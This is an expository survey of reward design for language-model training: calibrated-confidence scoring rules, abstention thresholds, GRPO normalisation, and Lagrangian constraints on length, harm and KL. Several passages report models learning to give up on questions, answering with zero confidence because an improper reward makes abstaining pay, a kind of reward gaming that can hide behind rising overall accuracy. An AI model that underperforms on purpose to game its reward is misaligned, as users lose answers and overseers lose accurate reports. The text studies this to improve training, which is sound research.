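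Small steps don't always lead there. For $k = 2$, the slope of the reward is $4p - 1$, so when accuracy is below 25%, even a slight improvement lowers the reward. Between 25% and 50%, a slight improvement raises it, but giving up completely would still earn a higher reward.

To say which rewards are safe, Tan and colleagues describe any such scheme with two functions: a right answer at confidence $c$ earns $f(c)$, and a wrong one earns $g(c)$. The expected reward is $p f(c) + (1-p)g(c)$. For this to peak at $c = p$, whatever $p$ is, its slope has to vanish there:

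$$p f'(p) + (1-p)g'(p) = 0.$$

The reward for a right answer, $f$, must also never fall as stated confidence rises, and the reward for a wrong answer, $g$, must never rise. A pure correctness reward meets these conditions because both functions are flat, but it makes every stated confidence equally good. Honest confidence is the only optimum if $f$ strictly rises and $g$ strictly falls.

The reward must also encourage the model to become more accurate. When the model reports its confidence honestly, the slope of the expected reward in $p$ is $f(p) - g(p)$, so greater accuracy raises the expected reward as long as a right answer receives more than a wrong one at the same confidence. Since $f$ rises and $g$ falls, this gap is smallest at zero confidence, and checking $f(0) \ge g(0)$ is enough. For the weighted Brier reward, the gap at zero is $1-k$, so the condition holds only if the weight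 $k$ is at most 1.

The log score fails this test at any weight, because the reward for a right answer goes to minus infinity as confidence approaches zero. Damani and colleagues showed the consequence with a small task. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and could either predict the next draw or answer "−1" with zero confidence. With the Brier reward, it was right 34.4% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.02. With the log reward, it answered "−1" on nearly every question, so its calibration was perfect and its accuracy was zero. However, accuracy with the log reward was still 59.5% on HotpotQA.

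Tan and colleagues tested the theory on two maths datasets (BigMath and the harder DeepMath-103K), on HotpotQA, and on a modified HotpotQA in which easy questions came with both relevant paragraphs, medium ones with one, and hard ones with neither. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B after training. "Brier-2" combines a correctness reward with a Brier score of weight 2, and "Log-1" combines it with a log score of weight 1.

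| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Log score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Log-1 | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier-2 | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier-1 (the RLCR reward) | 31.2% | 51.1% | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |

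Without a correctness reward, the model gave up on every question. Under Brier-2 on the modified HotpotQA, it gave up more often on hard questions, where the formula gives a higher expected reward for doing so. Accuracy fell by more than half on those questions and by about a sixth on easy ones. Log-1, which has a break-even point of 65% instead of Brier-2's 50%, reduced accuracy further.

This kind of selective failure could be hard to notice because, as Tan and colleagues point out, overall accuracy may even rise during training if the model improves on some questions while giving up on others.

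The formula predicts when giving up scores better than trying, but not whether the model will learn to give up during training. Brier-2 left accuracy on the hard BigMath problems almost unchanged, although the model solved only about a third of them. On DeepMath, it reduced accuracy to zero even on the easy problems, which the correctness-trained model got right more than half the time. The model therefore gave up on some questions where an honest attempt would have scored better. Low accuracy early in training may have led it to give up, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the BigMath run also began at 25% accuracy and didn't collapse.

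Setting a minimum confidence makes the log score usable. In these experiments, the model reported a whole number from 0 to 100, which the training code converted to a probability no lower than 1/202. With a weight of about 0.19 on the log score, a right answer at that lowest probability still receives at least as much reward as a wrong answer at the same probability. Accuracy then stayed close to that of correctness-only training on every dataset.

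Tan and colleagues also trained Qwen 3 4B on DeepMath and the modified HotpotQA, and Google's Gemma 4 E2B on the latter only. They report that both models largely followed the theory. They trained Qwen 3 for only 150 to 200 steps and Gemma for 60, compared with 500 for Qwen 2.5. Gemma also needed a large extra reward for correct formatting to keep its training from collapsing.

### Rules with the same optimum can miss it in different directions

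A trained model's stated confidence $c$ never exactly matches its true chance $p$ of being correct, and scoring rules differ in how heavily they penalize overstatement and understatement. With the Brier score of weight 1, the penalty for a miss is $(c-p)^2$, so overstating by 20 points is penalized as much as understating by the same amount. Tan and colleagues constructed other safe schemes that penalize one direction less, and arranged them in a spectrum from overconfident to underconfident.

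The Brier-log hybrid, with $f(c) = c$ and $g(c) = c + \ln(1-c)$, is at the underconfident end. It resembles half the RLCR reward at low confidence and the log score at high confidence. Two adjustable families, Overconfidence-$k$ and Underconfidence-$k$, fall between the two ends, and both approach the RLCR reward as $k$ goes to zero.

The table's two penalty columns are calculated from the formulas, assuming the model has a 70% chance of being right. The last column shows the measured gap between average confidence and accuracy for Qwen 2.5 3B on BigMath, where a positive number means overconfidence.

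| Scheme | Cost of saying 90% | Cost of saying 50% | Measured gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 | +31.7 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.004 | 0.006 | +18.3 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 | +3.8 |
| Overconfidence-1 | 0.028 | 0.033 | +1.5 |
| Brier-1 | 0.040 | 0.040 | +2.4 |
| Underconfidence-1 | 0.056 | 0.046 | +1.9 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 | −4.2 |
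| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 | +0.5 |

The gap generally shrinks down the table, but not at every row. The hybrid, which penalizes overconfidence most, ended almost exactly on target, while Underconfidence-4 ended below the target. The trend also held on the other datasets and models, except for Qwen 3 4B on DeepMath, where the model often broke the required output format.

The size of the penalties probably explains some of the trend. Overconfidence-1000 penalizes a claim of 90% confidence only about a tenth as much as Brier-1 does, and the model began training with an average confidence of 95%. The penalty may have been too weak to move the model far in 500 steps. This differs from a steady offset, in which a competing reward moves the optimum itself.

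A scheme at the underconfident end can reduce accuracy even when it meets all the conditions. For a question with a 30% chance of success, an honest attempt earns 0.30 under the correctness reward, 0.09 under Brier-1 and only 0.05 under the hybrid. Trying always earns more than giving up, but sometimes only slightly more. On DeepMath, the hybrid-trained model correctly answered 33% of easy problems, 23% of medium ones and 29% of hard ones, compared with 53%, 39% and 42% for correctness-only training. Tan and colleagues describe the safe schemes as largely similar in accuracy to correctness-only training, which is true on the other three datasets. The weak incentive may explain the exception, although they didn't test this.

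Even a well-calibrated model can look badly calibrated on part of the data. On BigMath, the Brier-1 model had an overall calibration error of 0.02, but it got 95% of easy problems right while stating an average confidence of 86%. Since its average confidence over all problems was close to its accuracy, it must have been overconfident by roughly 20 points on the hard ones. The difficulty labels came from another model's success rate, which Qwen didn't have access to. If a model can't fully tell easy problems from hard ones, the best it can do is state a confidence between the two success rates.

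### Thresholds for abstaining

Sometimes a developer only wants the model to answer when it is sure enough. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in a *Nature* paper called *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proposed a reward for this. As Tan and colleagues describe it, a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is the chosen threshold. Answering has an expected reward of

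$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. For a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points, and for 90% it costs 9.

With a single threshold, the model learns only whether its confidence is above or below that threshold. Damani and colleagues tested a related reward that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for abstaining, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 50%. When they later told the model to answer every question and state its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31, not much better than the 0.37 for a model rewarded only for correctness. They add that rewarding abstention can discourage a model from attempting difficult questions, which stops it from learning from them.

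Using every threshold at once turns this into a scoring rule. Stating a confidence of $c$ amounts to agreeing to answer at every threshold below $c$ and to abstain at every threshold above it. If the developer gives threshold $t$ a weight of $w(t)$, the total rewards are

$$f(c) = \int_0^c w(t)\,dt, \qquad g(c) = -\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt.$$

Tan and colleagues proved that this meets their conditions for any non-negative, continuous weighting that makes the first integral finite. Conversely, every safe scheme has this form, apart from constants added to the two rewards.

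Two of the schemes in the table differ in how they weight the thresholds. Weighting all thresholds equally gives exactly the Brier-log hybrid. Setting $w(t) = 2(1-t)$ gives the RLCR reward, which puts less weight on the high thresholds, where the penalty for a wrong answer is largest. A developer who cares mainly about whether the model can be trusted when its stated confidence is 95% should therefore give the high thresholds more weight.

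Tan and colleagues also describe how to make a model give up on purpose when its confidence is low, by shifting the rewards for right and wrong answers so that they cross at a chosen confidence. But giving up can still be worthwhile above that point. Brier-2's rewards cross at 25%, yet a wrong answer at zero confidence earns a higher expected reward until the model's confidence reaches 50%. With a Brier-type reward, the crossing has to be at half the confidence below which the model is meant to give up.

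### The training algorithm can undo the scoring rule

Under a proper scoring rule, calibrated confidence earns the highest average reward, but the common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), usually divides rewards by each group's standard deviation. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that GRPO induces overconfidence when outcomes depend on chance. Tan and colleagues attribute this overconfidence to dividing by the standard deviation.

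A forecasting question shows how this can happen. Suppose an event has a true probability of $p$ and the model states $q$. The event either happens or doesn't, so every forecast in the group faces the same outcome. If it happens, raising $q$ slightly improves the Brier reward at a rate of $2(1-q)$. If it doesn't, raising $q$ worsens the reward at a rate of $2q$. The average push on confidence is

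$$2p(1-q) - 2(1-p)q = 2(p-q),$$

which vanishes at the true probability, as it should.

When the forecasts in a group are close together, the standard deviation of their rewards is proportional to the same rate. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the rate, so the push is equally strong in either direction. The average push becomes $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, which doesn't depend on the stated confidence. For an event with a 70% chance, the push is upward even when the stated confidence is 99%. For an event with a 30% chance, the push is toward 0%, which is also overconfident.

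The problem is smaller when a group contains both right and wrong answers, because they share one divisor and the cancellation doesn't occur. It remains on questions where the sampled answers are all right or all wrong. Damani and colleagues left out the division, as did Tan and colleagues.

Another change to the algorithm is to apply the calibration reward only to the part of the response that states the confidence. Damani and colleagues took a model they had already trained for correctness and continued training it with the Brier score as the only reward. When the update covered the whole response, accuracy fell to zero and the model gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. When the update covered only the analysis and the confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0%, since nothing rewarded the model for changing its answers.

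Its calibration error was 0.08, which is fairly good, but its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The right answer had higher confidence than the wrong one in 53% of comparisons, versus 69% for RLCR. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model already trained for correctness may be a poor starting point, or that learning correctness and calibration together helps with both.

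Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) also separate reasoning from confidence, in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. Their confidence reward depends on the absolute distance between confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy, instead of the raw outcome of 0 or 1. Tan and colleagues point out that this reward still isn't a proper scoring rule, so it doesn't guarantee that honest confidence scores best.

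### Does calibration carry over to unfamiliar tasks?

Calibration learned on one dataset carried over only partly to others. Damani and colleagues tested their HotpotQA-trained models on six other datasets. The average calibration error was 0.21 for RLCR, compared with 0.46 for training on correctness alone, but this was still seven times RLCR's error on HotpotQA. The errors varied widely between tasks.

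| Task | RLCR accuracy | RLCR calibration error | Calibration error, correctness only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 60.8% | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 41.5% | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 45.4% | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.3% | 0.30 | 0.09 |

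The model is overconfident on some tasks and underconfident on others. On SimpleQA, only 12% of answers are right, so an error of 0.34 must come mostly from overconfidence. On CommonsenseQA, 91% are right, which leaves little room for overconfidence, so the model must be mostly underconfident. RLCR does best on TriviaQA, where its accuracy is close to its accuracy on HotpotQA. This suggests that the model carries over a typical level of confidence from its training questions and doesn't adjust it enough when a task is much harder or easier.

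The correctness-trained model looks better on CommonsenseQA, but only by luck. It states 85% to 100% confidence regardless of the question, which is about right for a task with 91% accuracy.

One SimpleQA question asks who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The correctness-trained model gave a wrong name with 100% confidence. The RLCR model also gave a wrong name, but with 25% confidence, after noting that the person was not well known in the field. Calibration training didn't give it the missing fact, but the low confidence would have warned a user.

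RLCR also scores each answer separately, so it doesn't penalise a model for giving high confidence to several answers that can't all be true. Damani and colleagues sampled different answers to the same question and added up the model's confidence in each, which shouldn't exceed 100% in total. The sums were close to 100% on HotpotQA but exceeded it on unfamiliar tasks.

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models on maths with RLCR and tested them on six datasets of other kinds. The average error was between 0.20 and 0.28, compared with about 0.5 after training for correctness alone. However, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, was less accurate on maths with RLCR (52.1%) than without it (59.5%). The two Qwen models lost two points or less.

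The paper's own method asks the model for a second number, its confidence in its reasoning. If the answer is right, the method penalizes the squared difference between the two confidences. If the answer is wrong, it penalizes the square of the reasoning confidence. This reduced the error on unfamiliar tasks to between 0.16 and 0.19, and the Llama model recovered more than half of its lost accuracy.

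The added penalties also move the optimum. If both have the same weight $\lambda$ and the model can choose both numbers freely, the best answer confidence is

$$\frac{p}{1+\lambda p(1-p)}$$

instead of $p$. With $\lambda = 1$, a model that is right half the time should say 40%. The method therefore builds in some underconfidence, which may be part of why it helps models that would otherwise be overconfident on new tasks. On a task where a model is already underconfident, the same shift would make matters worse.

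Scoring rules have similar limits outside reinforcement learning. Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, trained a model that passes its input through the same layers up to eight times and gives a probability for each possible answer after every pass. The training loss after each pass was the sum of two proper scoring rules. On a test set drawn largely from unfamiliar sources, accuracy rose from 70.4% after three passes to 72.0% after eight, but calibration error also rose, from 0.082 to 0.093. Most answers had stopped changing by the fourth pass, but the model's confidence in them kept increasing.

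## Constraints that hold an average at its target

A developer who penalizes distance from a target has to guess how heavy the penalty should be, and the level still settles off target when another part of the reward pulls it away. Constrained training instead adjusts the weight on the trait during training, raising it when the average level is too low and lowering it when the average is too high.

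Such a problem is formally called a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions and one reward to maximise. The constrained version adds other scores and requires the average of each to meet a threshold. For a language model, the main reward might be helpfulness and the constrained score might be length, harmfulness or political stance.

### A weight that adds up past errors

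Let $r$ be the main reward for a response, $x$ its measured level and $\theta$ the target for the average. The problem is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[x] = \theta.$$

The standard approach combines both parts into one expression, the Lagrangian, with a learned weight $\xi$ (the Lagrange multiplier) on the constraint:

$$L(\pi,\xi) = \mathbb{E}[r] + \xi\,(\mathbb{E}[x]-\theta).$$

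Training alternates between two updates. First, the policy takes a step toward a higher average of $r + \xi x$, with $\xi$ held fixed. Then the multiplier changes according to the miss,

$$\xi \leftarrow \xi + \eta\,(\theta - m),$$

where $m$ is the average level in the latest batch and $\eta$ is a step size.

Suppose the average $m$ starts at 0.2, the target is 0.5, and the main reward is a KL penalty of $(m-0.2)^2$. Adding a squared-miss penalty four times as heavy would leave the average at 0.44. With a multiplier $\xi$, the best average is $0.2 + \xi/2$. If $\xi$ starts at 0 and the step size $\eta$ is 0.5, the first miss of 0.3 raises $\xi$ to 0.15 and the average to 0.275. The second update raises them to about 0.26 and 0.33. As long as the policy settles between updates, each round removes a quarter of the remaining miss, so the multiplier converges to 0.6 and the average to 0.5.

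This is integral control, because the multiplier is proportional to the sum of past misses. It leaves no steady offset, since the multiplier keeps changing until the miss is zero. In real training, the level can still overshoot and oscillate. The usual guarantees are little help because they cover only the average over a whole run, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that nobody can average the parameters of a large model.

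Many implementations also cap the multiplier to keep training stable. In the example, a cap of 0.4 would stop the average at 0.4 and bring back the steady offset.

### Inequalities and equalities

Often a developer only wants the average to be at least $\theta$, or at most $\theta$. The multiplier then has to stay at zero or above. For a lower limit, the update becomes

$$\mu \leftarrow \max(0,\ \mu + \eta\,(\theta - m)).$$

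While the average is below the limit, $\mu$ grows, which increases the reward for the trait. Once the average is above the limit, $\mu$ shrinks, and when it reaches zero the constraint no longer affects training.

Under an equality constraint, the multiplier can be positive or negative. Suppose that the run above also includes a second reward worth 0.8 points per unit of the trait. Without any constraint, the average would settle at 0.6. This already satisfies a requirement of "at least 0.5", so that constraint's multiplier falls to zero and the average stays at 0.6. Under an equality constraint, the multiplier falls to −0.2, which adds a penalty on the trait and returns the average to 0.5.

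An inequality constraint can still hold an average at its target if the developer knows which way the rest of training pushes the average. If the main reward always favours longer answers, an upper limit on average length will keep the average at that limit. Two inequalities keep the average within a band: with a floor of 0.45 and a ceiling of 0.55, both multipliers can be zero while the average is between them.

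### The adaptive KL coefficient

Researchers have used a controller of this kind on language models since 2019. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to summarise articles and to continue text in a chosen style. Runs with the same KL penalty weight $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the starting model, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, they therefore chose a target KL divergence and adjusted $\beta$ after each update:

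$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t).$$

One experiment used a target divergence of 8. If the measured divergence is 10, the relative error is 25%, which the rule clips to 20%, and $\beta$ rises by 2%. If the measured divergence is 7.6, the error is −5% and $\beta$ falls by 0.5%. $\beta$ can change by at most 2% per update, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates.

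Ziegler and colleagues call this a proportional controller because each change in $\beta$ is proportional to the error. But $\beta$ accumulates those changes, so it behaves like the integral controller above. Because $\beta$ stays positive, it can weaken the pull toward the reference model but can't reverse it. The target therefore works as an upper limit, which training reaches because the reward keeps pushing the policy away from the reference model.

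In one test of the controller, reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), the reward began to fall partway through training because the policy had moved so far that the KL penalty outweighed everything else. A coefficient that changes slowly makes this more likely. The method is still in use. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls it the standard adaptive controller, and *Pixelis* (2026) uses a more elaborate version on an 8-billion-parameter model to keep the divergence per token between 0.10 and 0.20.

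### The first direct test on language models

The adaptive coefficient controls how far the model moves, regardless of direction. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) tested whether multipliers could hold the rewards themselves at chosen levels. The experiment is small by today's standards, but it compared several ways of encoding the same targets.

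GPT-2 was trained with two rewards to write the next turn in conversations from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday dialogues. One reward was METEOR, which measures how closely the words and phrasing match what the person in the transcript said. The other came from a classifier that checked whether the model's turn had the same intent as the person's, such as asking a question or giving information.

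To find the targets, they first trained models to maximise one reward at a time, with no KL penalty. Each time, a separate quality score rose and then fell. They call the reward level at which quality peaked the proxy point, since beyond it the reward is no longer a good proxy for quality. Because the two rewards are correlated, they also fitted a surface to the quality score as a function of both and took its highest point. The experiments used thresholds of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

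The quality score was an average of automatic measures of word overlap and diversity, with no human ratings. Moskovitz and colleagues chose these measures so that pushing either reward too far would lower the score. The experiment can therefore show whether stopping at a peak helps, but not how often human judgements have such a peak.

They compared four ways of using the thresholds, all built on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

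| Variant | What it maximises | Requirement on each score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared miss | Closeness to both thresholds, with fixed weights | None | Lower quality than the floor and equality versions |
| Floor | Closeness to the starting model | At or above its threshold | Second best at the end; intent kept rising past its threshold |
| Ceiling | Weighted sum of both scores | At or below its threshold | Stayed below the thresholds; unstable |
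| Equality | Closeness to the starting model | Equal to its threshold | Approximately hit both; best at the end |

On average over five runs, the equality version finished only slightly ahead of the floor version. The difference fits the theory, because a floor cannot pull a score back down. Moskovitz and colleagues had warned that one score might keep rising past its threshold while training was still improving the other. They think the rise in the intent score may explain the floor version's slightly lower quality.

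The ceiling version has conflicting objectives because it must maximise the same scores that it has to hold down. The reward pushes both scores up when they are below their ceilings, and the multipliers push them back down when they are above. Moskovitz and colleagues show a run in which the multipliers and both scores swung widely, and they attribute the ceiling version's weaker results to this instability.

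In the squared-miss variant, the reward for a response was

$$-\sum_i \alpha_i\,(r_i - \theta_i)^2,$$

where $r_i$ is the score on measure $i$, $\theta_i$ its threshold and $\alpha_i$ a weight chosen by hand. The weights matter because the two scores have different scales and the policy can't always meet both thresholds at once. A 10% miss is 0.023 on METEOR and 0.048 on intent, so with equal weights the squared penalty for intent is more than four times as large. The KL penalty also pulls against both terms. The weights therefore decide which miss the policy tolerates. Moskovitz and colleagues chose them from ten trial runs. A learned multiplier keeps growing while its own score is off target, so the scale of the score affects how fast it corrects the miss but not where it stops.

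The squared miss has another problem here, because each response scores either 1 for matching the intent or 0 for not matching it. With a threshold of 0.48, a match misses by 0.52 and a mismatch by 0.48. If the penalty applies to each response, as it appears to in the formula, it slightly favours never matching. An average constraint avoids this because it can be met when 48% of responses match.

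With learned weights, quality also depended less on the length of training. Moskovitz and colleagues took ordinary PPO, with fixed weights tuned for 128,000 steps, and the equality version, and ran both for three times that long. The equality version's quality was more stable.

### Where the threshold comes from

A multiplier can hold an average at 0.48, but someone must first work out that 0.48 is the right target. When Moskovitz and colleagues lowered both reward thresholds by 10%, quality rose faster at first but levelled off lower. When they raised both by 10%, training put little weight on staying close to the starting model and pushed the scores past the useful range. Thresholds that accounted for the correlation between the rewards worked better than thresholds found for each reward separately.

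Finding the thresholds took ten training runs, so the researchers also tried searching within a single run. They used a simple hill-climbing method to choose a pair of thresholds, trained the model toward them with the equality version, and used the quality score to choose the next pair. This took much less compute and reached good results, though one search ended at a local optimum. The search also had to start near the untrained model's scores, or it would try pairs the model couldn't reach. It still relied on regular measurements of true quality, which are the expensive part if people have to supply them.

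Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, repeated the equality method on a larger model, the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca. They trained it against reward models of 0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters and used a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. To set the threshold, they found the point in each of several unconstrained runs where the gold reward began to fall, and used the most cautious of these points.

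The multiplier kept the small model's reward near the threshold, but the gold reward continued to change. Response lengths also varied unpredictably, more than with any other method tested. Many different policies can have the same average score on a reward model, so training can move between them without changing that average. The threshold came from runs that reached that score in a different way, so the same score doesn't necessarily mean the same quality.

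Dai and colleagues included the equality method as a baseline for their own method, which penalises responses unlike the reward model's training data and reached the highest gold reward. They also used one reward model instead of two scores and limited the multiplier differently. Even so, the multiplier held the average at its target, and the failure came from relying on a single score to represent quality.

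### Later work on larger models

Most recent work uses one-sided limits. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard constrained objective as maximising helpfulness while keeping average harmfulness below a threshold. A one-sided limit suits harmfulness, which can be too high but not too low. Researchers have tested the same constrained methods in more varied ways on response length.

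*LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) and *LACONIC* train a model to maximise correct answers while keeping its average response length within a budget. A multiplier sets the strength of the length penalty. If the penalty applies to every token, it rewards the model for shortening responses that are already short, and in LACONIC's tests this drove the model toward extremely short outputs. Both methods therefore penalise only tokens over the budget, but still adjust the multiplier according to the average length of all responses. If that average stays within the budget, the multiplier falls to zero and training continues without a length penalty.

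The table shows average lengths in tokens on tests after training. AIME is a hard maths competition, AMC and MATH contain easier problems, and MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects.

| Method and model size | Budget in training | AIME 2024 | Easier maths | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEASH, 1.5 billion parameters | 4,000 | 6,779 | 4,230 (AMC) | 2,222 |
| LEASH, 4 billion | 12,000 | 14,211 | 8,873 (AMC) | 3,900 |
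| LEASH, 4 billion | 8,000 | 12,086 | 7,277 (AMC) | 3,406 |
| LACONIC, 1.5 billion | 2,000 | 3,976 | 1,556 (MATH) | not shown |

An average budget lets the model use more tokens on hard problems. LACONIC's model used less than half as many tokens as the original across four maths tests, and its accuracy fell only from 51.1% to 50.3%. But the budget applies to the average over the training problems, so a harder or easier mix gives a different average. LACONIC also cut responses off at about 4,000 tokens in training, so the training average couldn't reflect the full length of longer responses, while the tests allowed 32,000.

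LEASH also doesn't penalize wrong answers for extra length. It gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, subtracts the length penalty, and then limits the result to between −1 and 1. A wrong answer already has the minimum score, so the penalty can't lower it, however large the multiplier grows. This may be part of why lengths on hard problems stayed so far over budget.

Li and colleagues also ran each setting with a fixed penalty weight. With the 4,000-token budget, the learned weight gave shorter responses on the maths tests (5,873 tokens on average, compared with 6,635) and higher accuracy (33.9%, compared with 31.5%). With the 8,000-token budget, the two versions had nearly the same results, which suggests that a fixed weight can do just as well if it happens to be close to the right value.

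A developer can also swap the two roles, minimising length while keeping accuracy above a threshold, as *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) does. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) tests this on grade-school maths. Its 7-billion-parameter model answered 88.7% of problems correctly, while an earlier method without learned multipliers sacrificed accuracy for shorter answers and reached 76.8%.

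Their main finding is about GRPO's division of rewards by each group's standard deviation. If the developer adds the weighted constraint to the reward before this division, the multiplier no longer has its intended effect. The effective weight on constraint $k$ becomes

$$\tilde\lambda_k = \lambda_k\,\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_S},$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the learned weight, $\sigma_k$ the spread of the constraint score within the group and $\sigma_S$ the spread of the combined reward. Suppose that one response in a group of 16 breaks a rule, while half of them succeed at the task. The spreads are 0.24 and 0.5, so with equal multipliers the rule counts only about half as much as the task. In another group, the proportions will be different. Girgis and colleagues instead standardise each score separately and then apply the multipliers.

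The first test used a simple grid world, where an agent had to reach a goal while stepping on lava and running low on battery each at most 1% of the time. When the scores were standardised separately, both rates rose toward the 1% limit as the multipliers relaxed. Combining the scores before standardising them made both rates drop almost to zero early in training and stay there, so the agent was far more cautious than the limits required.

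On a driving benchmark, a 3-billion-parameter model was trained to satisfy each of three rules in 99% of scenes. On real scenes, training raised the rate of avoiding at-fault collisions from 95.3% to 95.7%, staying on the drivable area from 78.9% to 92.8%, and driving in the right direction from 97.8% to 98.9%. The model improved most on the rule where it had been worst, but it missed all three targets, and on synthetic scenes it met each rule only 83% to 90% of the time. A multiplier can push a model toward a target but can't make it capable of reaching it. When the scores were combined first, the model stayed on the drivable area in 88.7% of scenes, although training had put nearly the maximum weight on that rule.

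### Scatter around a correct average

Individual responses can be far from the threshold even when their average equals it. A multiplier only adds a reward or penalty proportional to each response's level, so it doesn't reduce the spread among responses.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls the one-sided form of this problem safety compensation. In its example, two responses have harm scores of −10 and 5, where anything above 0 is unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the pair meets the limit even though the second response is unsafe.

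The same thing happened in training. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model started with an average harm score of 7.51, above the limit of 0, and 58.4% of its responses were over the limit. SafeRLHF, an established method that constrains the average with a multiplier, lowered the average to −6.92, but 23.3% of the responses were still over the limit. In another experiment, Peng and colleagues started from a model whose average was already acceptable, although nearly half of its responses weren't. Constraining the average therefore brought no further improvement.

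Their own method replaces each harm score $C$ with $\max(C,0)$, so a very safe response can't make up for an unsafe one. The average of the new scores is zero only if every response is within the limit. The share of acceptable responses rose to 91.5% on the Llama model and to 96.1% on Alpaca, where SafeRLHF had reached 90.6%. Average helpfulness was slightly higher than the starting model's in both cases, while SafeRLHF had lowered it.

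For a target with two wrong directions, the equivalent is to constrain the average squared miss:

$$\mathbb{E}[(x-\theta)^2] \le \delta.$$

On a scale from 0 to 1, setting $\delta = 0.01$ limits both the offset and the standard deviation to at most 0.1. (A constraint on a quantile would limit how many responses lie beyond a chosen level.) The developer has to choose $\delta$ as well as $\theta$. If $\delta$ is smaller than the model can achieve, the multiplier grows until it reaches its cap, and the constraint becomes an ordinary penalty with a fixed weight.

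## Why the level overshoots and oscillates during training

In the earlier example, a learned multiplier brought the average from 0.2 to 0.5 without overshoot, but only because the policy settled completely between multiplier updates. In real training, the policy usually takes only one or a few steps before the multiplier changes, so the level lags behind the multiplier. While the level is below the target, each update raises the multiplier further. By the time the level reaches the target, the multiplier is much larger than the value that would hold the level there, so the level keeps rising.

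The multiplier starts to shrink only once the level is above the target, and it keeps shrinking until the level comes back down to the target. By then the multiplier is too small, so the level falls below the target and the cycle starts again.

### The multiplier as a spring

A small model shows how large the overshoot can be. Let $x$ be the average level and 1 the target, and suppose the rest of training pulls the level toward 0. The task is to minimise $ax^2/2$ subject to $x = 1$, where $a$ sets the strength of that pull. If training takes very small steps, the policy and the multiplier $\xi$ follow

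$$x' = -a x + \xi, \qquad \xi' = \alpha(1-x),$$

where a prime means the rate of change over training and $\alpha$ is the multiplier's step size. Differentiating the first equation gives $x'' = -a x' + \xi'$. Substituting the second then gives

$$x'' + a x' + \alpha(x-1) = 0.$$

This is the equation for a weight on a spring, with $\alpha$ as the stiffness and $a$ as the friction. The damping ratio, $\zeta = a/(2\sqrt{\alpha})$, determines whether the level overshoots. If the ratio is 1 or more, a level that starts at rest approaches the target without crossing it. If the ratio is below 1, it overshoots by $e^{-\pi\zeta/\sqrt{1-\zeta^2}}$ times its initial distance from the target.

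With $a = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 1$, the damping ratio is 0.1. If the level and the multiplier both start at 0, the level overshoots its target of 1 by 73%, peaking at 1.73. The multiplier is 1.05 when the level first reaches 1, well above the 0.2 that would hold it there. The level then drops to 0.47 and climbs to 1.39. Each peak or trough is 73% as far from the target as the one before, and the tenth is the first within 5% of it.

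Slowing the multiplier down removes the overshoot. At $\alpha = 0.01$ the damping ratio is 1, and the level never crosses the target. However, the level takes about 60% longer to settle within 5% of the target than it does in the oscillating version.

### Adding friction with a proportional term

A better remedy is to make the multiplier respond to the level's movement as well:

$$\xi' = \alpha(1-x) - \beta x'.$$

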